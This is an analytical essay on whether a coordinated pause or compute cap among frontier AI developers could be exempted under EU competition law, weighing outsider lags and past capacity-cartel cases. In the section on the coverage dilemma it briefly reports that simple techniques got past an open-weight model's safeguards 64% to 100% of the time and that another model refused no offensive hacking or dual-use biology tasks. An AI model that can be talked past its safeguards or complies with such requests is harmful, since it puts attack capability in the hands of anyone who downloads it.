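| Months into the pause | Leaders, had they not paused | Leaders, paused | Outsider 3 months behind | Outsider 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours | 15 hours | 9 hours |
| 3 | 48 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours | 15 hours |
| 6 | 86 hours | 27 hours | 48 hours | 27 hours |

If an outsider is three months behind, the best model on the market six months into the pause has a time horizon of 48 hours, instead of the 86 hours it would have had without the pause. The pause still reduces the time horizon available to users, but by a factor of 1.8 instead of the 3.2 it would be with no outsider. If the outsider is six months behind, the best available model does not improve during the pause.

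The example depends on several assumptions:

- the leaders make no progress during the pause and release nothing they had already finished;
- the outsider keeps the pace it had before;
- its lag in time horizon is the same as its lag on general tests;
- the doubling time stays at 3.6 months;
- customers regard the outsider's models as real alternatives.

METR's method of estimating doubling times looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the assumed 3.6 months were off by 10%, a six-month pause would mean forgoing a gain of about 2.9 to 3.6 times. The horizons in hours are much less certain, since one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either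 direction.

The value of a 3.2-fold gain is harder to judge. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. He found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Real work may also improve more slowly than test results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, ordinary users would lose less from a pause than the table suggests, but the case for urgency would also be weaker.

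### Whether outsiders could keep their pace

The equal-pace assumption is the weakest of the five. AI now does part of the research that produces new AI, and the leaders have the best models for this work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The margin of error ran from 1.3 to three times, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. An outsider with weaker models may get less help from them. If it moved at half the leaders' former pace, it would need six months to close a three-month gap, and would catch up only on the last day of the pause.

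Outsiders can also learn from the leaders through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes less work than discovering how to produce such answers. The leaders' existing models would stay on sale during a pause, so outsiders could continue to distil them. Once an outsider caught up, however, it would have no stronger model to copy and would have to make its own advances. The table's outsider may therefore reach 27 hours on time and then slow down well short of 48.

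Whether outsiders copy the leaders matters for the fourth condition, because a company that only copies contributes little innovation of its own when the leaders stop. It is unclear how much outsiders depend on copying. Küsters and Kullas report that DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model with synthetic data, mainly 600,000 examples of reasoning, but a developer can generate such data with its own models instead of a leader's. An authority could ask outsiders for their training records and should look for advances they made before the leaders did.

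Leaders also leak other knowledge through publications and staff who change jobs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much leaders value what remains secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Limited access to chips particularly constrains Chinese outsiders. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and only about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The American share includes data centres owned by companies that are not likely signatories, such as Amazon. Quarterly additions to capacity are doubling every nine months, so an outsider's position could change considerably during a long pause. Some outsiders rent their computing power, and Google,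 a likely signatory, is one of the three largest cloud companies. If a signatory could refuse computing power to the remaining competitors, or raise its price, it would be harder to claim that those competitors were independent.

The leading labs that signed the agreement would also keep collecting user feedback and revenue during a pause. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed labs may be able to train directly on feedback from their users, and that only real revenue from AI leads to more investment. An outsider that caught up in month three would have to use its improved model to win customers quickly, before the leaders resumed development with more money and data.

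### European customers, prices and new entry

The fourth condition concerns the market in which European customers buy, so a strong laboratory in Beijing counts as a competitor only to the extent that those customers are willing to use its models. Open weights remove one obstacle, because a bank in Frankfurt can run a Chinese model on its own servers without sending data to China. The bank may still worry about hidden flaws or weak safeguards, and its regulator or its own security rules may bar the model.

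For customers who rule out Chinese models, the relevant lag is longer. On Raschka's figures, their best open-weight alternative would be Amazon's Ergo, which is about six months behind, so a six-month pause would end just as Ergo caught up. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, which could reduce its incentive to take Anthropic's customers. The obvious European alternative is Mistral, which investors valued at €11.7 billion in September 2025, according to Küsters and Kullas. It is a substantial company but small compared with Google. An authority might find that competition remains for a software start-up but not for a defence ministry, and it would then have to decide whether security-sensitive customers are a substantial part of the market.

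Outsiders can already restrain prices. Willison lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla study that found Chinese models drastically cheaper to use than American ones. Capacity limits these outsiders less than it did those in the shipping case, because any cloud company can run an open-weight model. If the signatories doubled their prices, customers could switch to Kimi without waiting for Moonshot to build a data centre.

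This pressure is strongest for tasks that open-weight models can already do. Interconnects describes a market in which open models make a task much cheaper once they can perform it, while the best closed models move on to more valuable tasks. A pause would stop the closed models from moving on, so outsiders would catch up on more of the leaders' business and affect prices more each month.

New companies could enter too, though rarely in time to affect a six-month pause. They would need scarce chips, connections to the power grid and engineers willing to switch from Nvidia's software, which most AI research relies on. Training data adds to the cost. Küsters and Kullas cite an OpenAI deal with News Corp worth more than $250 million over five years, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, about $3,000 per work. At that rate, licensing 100,000 books would cost a newcomer $300 million.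 In November 2025 a Munich court held that a model which memorises song lyrics reproduces them under copyright law, so selling in Germany may require further licences.

A suitable entrant could probably raise the money. AI start-ups raised $192.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, and Amazon's Ergo shows that a company with its own chips and cloud business can come within six months of the frontier. But investors would have to guess how long the pause would last. A longer pause would make entry more attractive, which would strengthen the developers' argument about potential competition, but it would also give newcomers more time to build what the signatories had agreed not to build.

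### The coverage dilemma

Strong outsiders make the fourth condition easier to meet, but they also make a pause less effective. Suppose the leaders would have built a dangerous model in four months, and an outsider three months behind them in seven. If the leaders pause for six months, they build it in month ten, but the outsider still builds one in month seven, so the pause delays the danger by three months. A two-year pause would delay it by the same amount. As long as outsiders keep their pace, a pause delays the danger by its own length or by the outsiders' lag, whichever is shorter.

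Hacking ability has already spread in this way. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and anyone could download it. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's own test supports their claim about the model's abilities. In that test, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

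Weak safeguards make the dilemma worse, because a pause by the more careful companies could let less careful ones take the lead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

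If Moonshot, Z.ai, Mistral and Amazon all signed the agreement, none of them would release a dangerous model early, but no outside competition in innovation would remain, which would create a problem under the fourth condition. If they all stayed out, the developers might satisfy that condition but fail the first, because the pause would hardly delay the danger and so would produce little benefit.

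The developers' best reply is that a short delay can be worthwhile if they use it well. Defenders with access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models arrived. If an outsider were three months behind, a two-month pause would allow two full months of such work. The outsider would still be one month behind when the pause ended, but it would put real competitive pressure on the signatories, who would know that they could lose their lead by waiting longer.

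Developers could improve on this by pausing only the capabilities where outsiders are furthest behind. The estimates put the best open-weight models three or four months behind in general ability but six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. An agreement limited to advanced hacking ability could then gain up to six months of safety while outsiders still competed closely for customers who want help with spreadsheets or customer service. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) offers some support for this distinction. It judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

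The difference between those lags may not last. AISI measured a cybersecurity lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 but only four to seven months in 2026, and Barry's estimate predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers relying on this reply would need new measurements of the specific ability they meant to restrict, preferably from private tests, and a list of the safety work they would finish before the outsiders caught up.

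## Past agreements to hold back technology or capacity

No EU court or authority has ruled on an agreement to slow down AI, so developers and regulators would have to argue from cases in other industries. In the closest cases, German carmakers held back cleaner diesel technology, and producers of fibres, bricks and beef agreed to cut capacity. The Commission fined the carmakers heavily but exempted the fibre and brick agreements. The beef agreement, the most recent of the capacity cases, never received an exemption.

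### The carmakers and their AdBlue tanks

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Carmakers can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. A car that injects more AdBlue generally cleans its exhaust better but empties its AdBlue tank sooner. A 16-litre tank lasts 16,000 km at one litre per 1,000 km and 8,000 km at two. A carmaker that wanted a cleaner car therefore had to find room for a bigger tank or ask drivers to refill more often.

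In its *Car Emissions* decision of July 2021 (case AT.40178), the Commission found that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had colluded from June 2009 to October 2014 on the use of AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. At regular technical meetings, they agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption, and exchanged commercially sensitive information. Each company could then be confident that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although all of them had the technology to do so. The case was separate from the scandal over software that cheated emissions tests.

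The Commission treated the conduct as a restriction by object, because Article 101(1) expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. It therefore did not have to prove that the agreement had increased pollution or car prices. This was the first cartel decision based solely on limiting technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing. The agreement's compatibility with the legal emission limits did not excuse it, since competition might have led the companies to do better than the law required.

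The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission. Developers in a secret pause would each have a similar incentive to report the others first.

The Commission also told the carmakers which kinds of cooperation raised no concerns. They could standardise the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the liquid and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. This cooperation made the technology cheaper or easier to use but left each company to decide how clean its cars would be. AI developers could probably cooperate similarly on a common format for incident reports or on software for running safety tests.

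*Car Emissions* is a strong precedent on whether a slowdown agreement restricts competition, but it gives almost no guidance on whether such an agreement eliminates competition. The companies admitted their part and settled the case, so nobody argued in court that the agreement met the four conditions for exemption. They would have had great difficulty showing that car buyers benefited. The fourth condition, that competition is not eliminated, might have been easier to meet, because Renault, Peugeot, Ford and others also sold diesel cars in Europe and could have offered cleaner ones.

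AI developers would reply that the carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, while a pause would hold back one that might endanger it. That difference could matter a great deal when an authority weighs the benefits under Article 101(3). It matters much less under Article 101(1), which the Irish beef case shows applies to an agreement with a restrictive object even if its aim is legitimate.

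The carmakers' conduct is a closer match for an agreement that limits safety work itself. If four developers agreed that 60 days of testing before release was enough, none of them could attract cautious customers by testing for 90. Developers can avoid this by agreeing only on a minimum, which leaves each of them free to do more. Washing-machine makers did this in the CECED agreement when they promised to drop their least efficient models.

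### Synthetic fibres and Dutch bricks

A compute cap is more like a limit on factory capacity. By the late 1970s, Europe's producers of polyester, nylon and acrylic fibres had many more plants than they needed. According to the record of British parliamentary debates (Hansard, 1980), major producers agreed in 1978 to reduce the surplus. The agreement also shared out deliveries among them, which the Commission would not accept.

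The producers signed a new agreement in October 1982 that dealt only with capacity. They planned to cut half a million tonnes, roughly a fifth of their capacity (Hansard, 1983). The signatories included most of the large producers in western Europe and had until the end of 1985 to make the cuts. The Commission exempted the agreement in its *Synthetic Fibres* decision of July 1984.

The main benefit was that the producers could make the same amount of fibre more cheaply by closing some plants and running the others at full capacity. A plant with fixed costs of €70 million a year spends €1,000 per tonne on them if it makes 70,000 tonnes, but only €700 if it makes 100,000. The Commission also thought that planned closures would give companies more time to retrain workers or find them other jobs.

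On the fourth condition, the Commission reasoned that producers competed on more than capacity. Each signatory still set its own prices and decided how much to make in its remaining plants. Customers could also turn to producers that had not signed, to importers or to other textile fibres. The agreement would also end soon.

Ten years later, in *Stichting Baksteen* (April 1994), the Commission exempted a similar plan covering most of the Dutch brick industry. Brickmakers permanently closed surplus brickworks, shared the cost of the closures and promised not to add capacity for a limited period. They had also wanted production quotas, but dropped them after the Commission objected. The Commission again found that enough competition remained, because the brickmakers still sold independently and competed with producers outside the agreement.

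Konrad (2002), a member of the European Parliament, later alleged in a written question to the Commission, *Anticompetitive forming of a cartel within the Netherlands brick industry*, that brick prices had risen dramatically and that a small number of companies dominated the Dutch market. Konrad also accused the participants of boycotting outsiders and of applying the exemption to expensive facing bricks that it did not cover. These allegations were not findings by an authority, but they illustrate a danger of judging an agreement in advance. Companies may go on cooperating in ways that the authority never approved.

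Both exemptions depended on "structural" overcapacity, a surplus that market forces were unlikely to remove soon. The Commission had defined it in 1982, in a passage that the Irish Competition Authority's *Notice on Agreements to Reduce Capacity* (2011) reproduces. Over a long period, all the companies concerned had to have suffered a significant fall in plant use and a drop in output, along with substantial operating losses, with no prospect of lasting improvement in the medium term.

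Frontier AI is in nearly the opposite position. Some developers are losing money, but they are also expanding. Developers have no large stock of unwanted computing power, and world capacity is growing very fast. Developers who cited *Synthetic Fibres* could fairly point out that, under a compute cap, they too would remain free to set prices and would face competition from outsiders. But they could not claim the benefit for which the Commission granted the exemption, because a cap would not put idle capacity to use.

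The Commission also looked favourably on smaller deals between two companies. Its *Commission Decision of 19 July 1984* (1984) concerned BP Chemicals and ICI, which each gave up one plastics business in Britain in favour of the other. Its *Commission Decision of 4 December 1986* (1987) covered agreements between the Italian groups ENI and Montedison to close, shrink or convert plants. In a similar AI agreement, one developer would abandon video models and another would abandon coding models. That might save computing power, but it would remove a competitor from each field and do little for safety unless the abandoned models were the dangerous ones.

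### The Irish beef case

By the late 1990s Ireland had too many slaughterhouses. Public support had encouraged companies to build plants whether or not there was demand for more beef. Farmers had also begun to spread their cattle sales more evenly over the year, so processors no longer needed as much capacity for seasonal peaks. Even at the busiest times, the surplus was about 32%. Consultants working for the government and the industry recommended in 1998 cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, and a task force set up by the agriculture minister agreed.

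In 2002 the ten main processors, with about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) to carry out the plan. Some members would leave the industry, taking with them about 25% of its capacity, or enough to process 420,000 cattle a year. The main terms were:

- **Closure.** Departing companies would shut their plants and stay out of Irish beef processing for two years. Nobody could use the land for that purpose for five years.
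- **Equipment.** They could sell their machinery only to buyers outside the island of Ireland, or to the remaining members as spare parts and back-up equipment.
- **Compensation.** The remaining members would pay for the closures through a levy of €2 per animal up to their usual volume and €11 for each animal above it.

The Irish High Court found that this agreement did not restrict competition. The remaining plants could handle all the cattle, and the court did not expect prices to rise. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the European Court of Justice whether such an agreement restricted competition by object. In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that it did. The agreement let the companies share the cost of persuading competitors to leave, whereas without it they could have raised their profits only by competing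 harder or by merging.

The plan's €11 levy also discouraged successful companies from growing, and its limits on selling plants and machinery kept out newcomers, who could have bought an old plant much more cheaply than they could build a new one. The companies argued that they were only trying to cope with a crisis, but the European Court of Justice held that neither this aim nor the time limits on the restrictions were relevant under what is now Article 101(1). Both could count only in assessing whether the exemption applied.

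A safety pause with a fixed end date would also fall under Article 101(1) if its object was to restrict competition, regardless of its purpose or short duration. The beef processors had more official encouragement than AI developers have received in Europe, but following the advice of a ministerial task force did not make their agreement lawful.

### Why spare capacity encourages competition

*Opinion of Advocate General Trstenjak* (2008), written by the Court's adviser in the case, explains how closing unneeded slaughterhouses could cause harm. A processor has to pay for its plant whether it is full or half-empty, so one with spare capacity has a strong reason to cut prices to attract more business. If all the processors get rid of their spare capacity together, that pressure to cut prices weakens, even if they go on producing as much beef as before.

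She illustrated the point with a market with only two suppliers, both with plenty of spare capacity. They agree that one will shut down, and the other can supply everyone. Total output stays the same, but the remaining supplier now has a monopoly. An authority that looked only at output would miss the loss of competition.

The agreement also interfered with how competition determines which companies survive. Normally the processors that are most efficient or best meet their customers' needs stay in business. Under the BIDS plan, a departing company had to close all its plants, so it could not close its worst and keep its best. Trstenjak described the plan as buying off competition.

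A coordinated AI pause would not have this effect, since every developer would stay in the market. But her reasoning extended beyond prices. She wrote that competition also serves consumers by supplying innovative products, and that agreements to restrict investment can interfere with this. A cap on training compute would be an agreement of this kind.

### What became of the exemption claim

The High Court had briefly considered the exemption in 2006 and thought that BIDS would not qualify, because it had not shown that consumers would receive a fair share of the benefits. After the European ruling, the Supreme Court sent the question back to the High Court in 2009. The Commission, unusually, submitted its own observations because it was concerned that companies in several industries were using the economic crisis to justify restrictive agreements.

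BIDS withdrew its claim in January 2011, before the High Court could decide it. It also agreed to pay a substantial part of the regulator's legal costs, according to *Agreements to reduce capacity in the Irish Beef processing industry are prohibited* by the CCPC, the present Irish competition regulator. The agreement therefore remained unlawful, but no court ever applied the fourth condition to it.

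A few months later, the Competition Authority considered a capacity agreement unlikely to meet the condition if the participants had a large market share and the agreement prevented other capacity from expanding or entering the market. A compute cap among the four leading developers would only partly fit that description. The four would have a large share and could not expand their training runs, but Moonshot, Mistral and Amazon could expand theirs.

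Relying on competition from outsiders is still risky for developers. The Irish regulator pointed out that an agreement that may eliminate competition in a substantial part of a market fails the condition even if the rest of the market remains competitive. A pause or cap could fail for this reason if security-sensitive customers rule out the outsiders' models.

### How much the old exemptions are worth

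*Synthetic Fibres* and *Stichting Baksteen* remain the most helpful decisions for developers, because in both the Commission accepted that most of an industry could cut capacity together without eliminating competition. The Competition Authority regards them as out of date. It notes that they contain little analysis, with only 55 and 45 short paragraphs, and that the 2004 Guidelines cite neither. It also rejects the distinction between temporary and structural overcapacity, because courts might wrongly assume that an agreement is acceptable whenever a surplus is structural.

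Its most important objection is that, in both decisions, the Commission seemed to ask whether the restrictions were indispensable to reducing capacity, not to achieving the efficiency gains. The difference is considerable for AI developers because a compute cap is almost by definition necessary to limit compute, but may not be necessary to make AI safer.

A national regulator's opinion does not overrule a Commission decision, but the Commission has moved towards the same view. On the day of the beef judgment, the European Commission (2008) welcomed it as confirmation that agreements between competitors to restrict capacity or production are hardcore restrictions. According to *Competition law enforcement* (2018), an article by the economic consultancy Oxera, the Commission's later position is that companies cannot use crisis cartels to remove excess capacity in a downturn. A developer who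 relied mainly on the two old exemptions would take a large risk. The exemptions better support the narrower point that an agreement does not automatically fail the fourth condition because the parties have a high combined market share.

Timing also matters more than it did in 1984. The Competition Authority considers that the four conditions must hold when the companies put their agreement into effect, not when they negotiate it. BIDS had suspended its plan during the litigation, so it would have needed evidence about the state of the beef market years after the companies had signed. In AI, such evidence can go out of date within weeks, because each new model changes how far the outsiders lag behind.

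### Compute as productive capacity

Limiting the computing power that models use to answer customers' questions would restrict production, because chips used this way are productive capacity in the ordinary sense, like a slaughterhouse or a brick kiln. Developers also use chips as research equipment, to train new models and run experiments. Limiting that use would mainly restrict technical development and investment.

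The usual proposal, a cap on the size of training runs, would therefore have a different effect from the cuts in the beef industry. A developer with 100,000 chips might use 60,000 for training and 40,000 to serve customers. If a cap reduced its training to 30,000 chips, it could move the other 30,000 to serving customers and raise its capacity there by 75%. It would then have a strong incentive to cut prices to keep those chips in use. On Trstenjak's reasoning, price competition would increase, whereas the beef agreement threatened to weaken it.

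This argument could help developers, but it has limits. They might cancel orders for new chips instead of moving the old ones, and some chips and data centres may be less suitable for serving customers. Above all, under paragraph 110 of the 2004 Guidelines, cheaper access to existing models could not make up for an end to competition in innovation.

A cap on each developer's total computing power would be much harder to defend. It would limit production as well as research, in an industry where capacity is scarce. When the fibre producers closed surplus plants, customers could still buy all the fibre they wanted. Under a compute cap, AI customers would pay more or wait longer for answers, and they would get weaker new models.

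Even for caps on training alone, the formula matters. The beef processors based their higher levy on each company's average share over the previous three years, which protected their existing positions. A compute cap that cut every developer's training runs by the same percentage would do something similar. A common ceiling would have a different effect, as an example with three developers shows.

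| Developer | Largest training run before the cap | After a 25% cut for everyone | Under a common ceiling of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0.75 | Up to 2 |

The percentage cut keeps A twice as large as B and four times as large as C. Under the common ceiling, B immediately matches A, and C can catch up if it has enough money and chips. The three would then compete mainly on the quality of their methods. An authority would probably find the common ceiling easier to accept under the fourth condition, but A has the most to lose from it and might refuse to sign.

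A compute cap could also leave signatories with chips they no longer need. In the beef case, the departing companies could not sell their plants to new competitors, and the Court counted this against the agreement. AI developers would face the same objection if they agreed not to rent idle chips to outsiders. Renting them out would strengthen competition, but an outsider could use the chips to train a model that the cap was meant to prevent. A possible compromise is to allow rentals for serving customers but forbid them for large training runs. That would relieve the shortage of capacity without undermining the cap, though it would still prevent outsiders from using those chips to compete in innovation.

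## Whether competition on price and quality can be enough

Developers in a coordinated pause would stop competing to build the next model, but they could still compete on price, speed and service. Paragraph 110 of the 2004 Guidelines suggests that this remaining competition would not satisfy the fourth condition, since it treats innovation as one of the most important forms of competition. The Commission's newer guidance is more lenient, at least for sustainability agreements.

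### The one-important-parameter test

In section 9.4.4 of the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission accepts that an agreement covering an entire industry may meet the fourth condition if the parties "continue to compete vigorously on at least one important parameter of competition". For example, an agreement that ends competition on quality or variety may meet the condition if price is also important in the industry and the parties remain free to set their own prices.

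Read literally, the Commission's wording could let a pause meet the condition even if every frontier developer had joined. But the Commission says only that such an agreement "may" pass, and the remaining competition must be vigorous and concern something important. Its example also involves a loss of quality or variety, which is less drastic than an end to the development of new products.

The same section allows competitors to jointly give up a polluting technology or an unsustainable ingredient, provided they still compete on the price or quality of the final product. An AI counterpart might be an agreement never to train models whose written reasoning humans cannot follow. Developers would lose one technique but could still compete to build the best model by other means.

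The European Commission applies the test to a hypothetical agreement among washing-machine makers with almost 100% of the market. They stop selling the three least efficient classes, which account for about 35% of sales. Buyers who would have chosen those machines pay at least €40 to €70 more. The Commission concludes that competition remains because the agreement affects only the range of models and leaves the makers free to compete on price and innovation. In another example, food manufacturers with 70% of sales recommend maximum fat levels, and the Commission thinks they may then compete to go below those levels. None of the chapter's five examples involves companies agreeing to stop developing better products.

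### Whether the test covers AI safety agreements

The test appears in a chapter on sustainability, a broad term. The law firm Luther notes that it can include worker protection and human rights, and that sustainability agreements are not a separate legal category. If an agreement also falls under another chapter of the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines and the two chapters conflict, the parties may rely on the more favourable one.

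Developers could present a pause as protecting human rights or making infrastructure more resilient, both of which the Commission lists as sustainability aims. But the list also includes fostering innovation, which a pause could hinder. Calling the agreement sustainable would not exempt it from Article 101.

Developers have a better argument for using the test even if AI safety is not a sustainability aim. The fourth condition has the same wording in the treaty for every kind of agreement and does not mention the parties' goals. If vigorous price competition is enough for washing machines, it is hard to see why the same amount would be too little for software. But the Commission could use the same reasoning to say that paragraph 110 applies to sustainability agreements too, and that its newer test covers only cases where the most important forms of competition survive.

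The Commission has left itself room to depart from the one-parameter test, since it warns that the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines are not a "checklist" to apply mechanically. But the Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) that the Commission needs good reasons to depart from rules of conduct it has published. National authorities have more freedom. In *Expedia* (2012), the Court held that they need not follow the Commission's notice on agreements too minor to matter. A national competition authority, or a court hearing a customer's claim for damages, could therefore reject the one-parameter test.

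### Metro and the forms of competition

The case law goes back to *Metro v Commission* (1977), decided by the Court of Justice (CJEU). Metro was a self-service wholesaler that kept its prices low by not offering credit, delivery or advice. SABA, a German maker of televisions and radios, refused to supply Metro because it did not meet SABA's conditions for wholesalers. The Commission had exempted parts of SABA's distribution system until July 1980, and Metro asked the Court to annul that decision but lost.

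The CJEU held that the treaty requires "workable competition", meaning enough competition to achieve the treaty's aims. The kind and intensity of competition may vary with the product and the structure of the industry. Price competition is "so important that it can never be eliminated", but it is not the only effective form and does not always have priority.

This helps developers because it directs a court to look at how competition works in their industry. But it does not establish that price competition alone is enough. Metro had complained about a loss of price competition, and the judges replied that other forms of competition also count. A pause raises the opposite problem, a loss of non-price competition. If non-price competition can be valuable enough to justify some rigidity in prices, losing it can also be serious when prices remain free.

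SABA's case was also much milder than a pause among leading developers would be. SABA had between 5% and 10% of the German market for home electronics and faced lively competition from other brands. Its restrictions applied to the distributors of its own products. Eight producers, including SABA, controlled about 90% of that market, and an agreement among all of them would have been a different case. Even for SABA's system, the CJEU told the Commission to ensure that prices did not become more rigid if other manufacturers set up similar networks.

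### GlaxoSmithKline and competition through innovation

In 1998 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) began charging Spanish wholesalers more for medicines they intended to resell abroad. Spain kept medicine prices low, so wholesalers could make money by exporting to countries such as the United Kingdom. GSK said it needed the profits it lost to these exports for research. The Commission refused to exempt the arrangement, but the Court of First Instance (2006) annulled the refusal because the Commission had not properly examined GSK's argument about innovation, which has a "central role" in the industry.

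Forrester and Dawes (2008), in *Parallel Trade in Prescription Medicines in the European Union*, point out that the court saw drug companies as competing on innovation rather than price. Forrester was one of GSK's lawyers in the case, but the judgment supports this reading. The court reasoned that a company facing healthy competition in innovation would have every interest in reinvesting at least part of its extra profit in research.

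The judgment therefore supports the stricter view of a pause. If competition in innovation can be important enough to help justify restricting price competition, an authority can hardly treat it as dispensable when companies agree to end it. Developers also could not argue, as GSK did, that the agreement would fund research, unless they meant safety research, because a pause would stop much of the research that profits normally finance.

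But innovation is the main form of competition in medicines partly because governments set or control prices and patients rarely choose a prescription drug by its cost. AI developers, by contrast, set their own prices, and customers can compare those prices. An authority would therefore need evidence about AI customers before concluding that innovation matters more to them than price.

*GlaxoSmithKline* is also limited as a precedent on the fourth condition. The lower court annulled the Commission's refusal of an exemption because the Commission's analysis was inadequate, so the court did not grant the exemption itself. In 2009 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment but rejected the lower court's view that the agreement was not a restriction by object.

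Another judgment about GSK's medicines, *Lelos* (2008), shows that the parameter of competition that matters can change with circumstances. Forrester and Dawes quote the Court of Justice as treating price competition between distributors and parallel traders as the only form possible while a patent protects a medicine. Similarly, several cloud companies can run the same open-weight AI model. Unless they modify it, they cannot offer a better version, so they compete on price, speed and reliability. That competition would continue during a pause, but it would not produce a more capable model.

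### What the washing-machine makers gave up

The Commission's hypothetical resembles a real case, *CECED*, named after the European association of household-appliance makers. The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000) exempted an agreement to stop making or importing inefficient washing machines. The original signatories held about 90% of the European Economic Area market, and later members raised that to about 95%.

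The companies dropped classes E, F and G at the end of 1997 and most of class D two years later, with exceptions for some small or slow-spinning machines. These classes made up only 10% to 11% of machines sold in 1997, but the agreement had a much larger effect on choice, removing 1,718 of the 2,730 models on the market in 1995 (nearly 63%). The European Commission found that the agreement had the object of restricting competition. Companies that made only efficient machines no longer had to worry that rivals would undercut them with cheap, wasteful ones.

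The European Commission relied on customer preferences in assessing the fourth condition. The main distributors agreed that price, brand image and technical features could influence buyers more than energy efficiency did. All the manufacturers had access to the technology for classes A to C and could reach the minimum standard in different ways. Outsiders could still make and import less efficient machines. A Commission official adds in a summary in the *EC Competition Policy Newsletter* (2000) that the agreement did not directly affect 90% of sales.

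The companies could also still compete on innovation. The European Commission expected the agreement to direct research towards machines more efficient than class A, which would eventually give manufacturers new ways to differentiate their products. But it thought technical limits made such improvements unlikely in the medium term. Competition to improve energy efficiency may therefore have been weak at the time, but the companies had not agreed to weaken it.

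A coordinated pause would remove products from the top of the range, whereas the appliance makers in *CECED* gave up their least efficient machines and could still build better ones. Their agreement would have resembled a pause if they had kept selling classes A to G and promised not to develop anything more efficient than class A. The decision is more useful to developers who agree on a minimum standard, such as basic protection against theft of model weights, and leave one another free to exceed it.

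The washing machine market also differed from the AI market. The European Commission described it as nearly saturated, with stable sales volumes, a considerable fall in the value of sales, and large retailers with strong bargaining power. Factories ran at up to about 75% of capacity on average. Price competition was therefore plausible. By contrast, demand for AI is growing fast and computing power is scarce.

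### Which facts decide between the two readings

The lenient and strict readings lead to the same result in many industries. If customers care mostly about price and products change little from year to year, vigorous price competition satisfies both. The results differ when customers mainly want new products. Under the strict reading, price competition then cannot make up for lost competition in innovation. Similarly, the shipping lines could not make up for lost price competition with better service, because price mattered more to their customers.

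An authority should first examine how customers choose between developers. Suppose that a 20% price cut usually wins a developer 3% of its rivals' business, while a clearly better model wins 25%. Innovation is then the main parameter of competition, and most of the competition for customers would be lost even if developers kept cutting prices. If the price cut won 20% and the better model 22%, price would also be an important parameter, and it would be much easier to accept that the remaining competition is enough.

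These averages can hide differences between groups of customers. A company that sorts customer emails may already have an adequate model and want it cheaper, while a drug laboratory may want the most capable model at almost any price. Competition could survive for customers like the email company but disappear for those like the laboratory, so the authority would need to know how much of the market each group represents.

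An assessment should check whether companies competed vigorously on price before the agreement, because if they did not, price competition is unlikely to protect customers afterwards. Price competition may also depend on innovation. If developers cut prices mostly when a rival launches a better model, a pause that ends the launches may also end the price cuts, even though it does not mention prices.

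### What AI companies compete on

Prices have fallen considerably for businesses, which usually pay by the token. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and $5 for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. By Willison's figures, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 in October 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored almost as well, cost half that.

Anthropic's price cuts came with new models, so they do not show what would happen to prices without launches. OpenAI's June 2025 price cut is better evidence because it applied to an existing model, o3, whose price fell by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens. But OpenAI launched a stronger version, o3-pro, at the same time.

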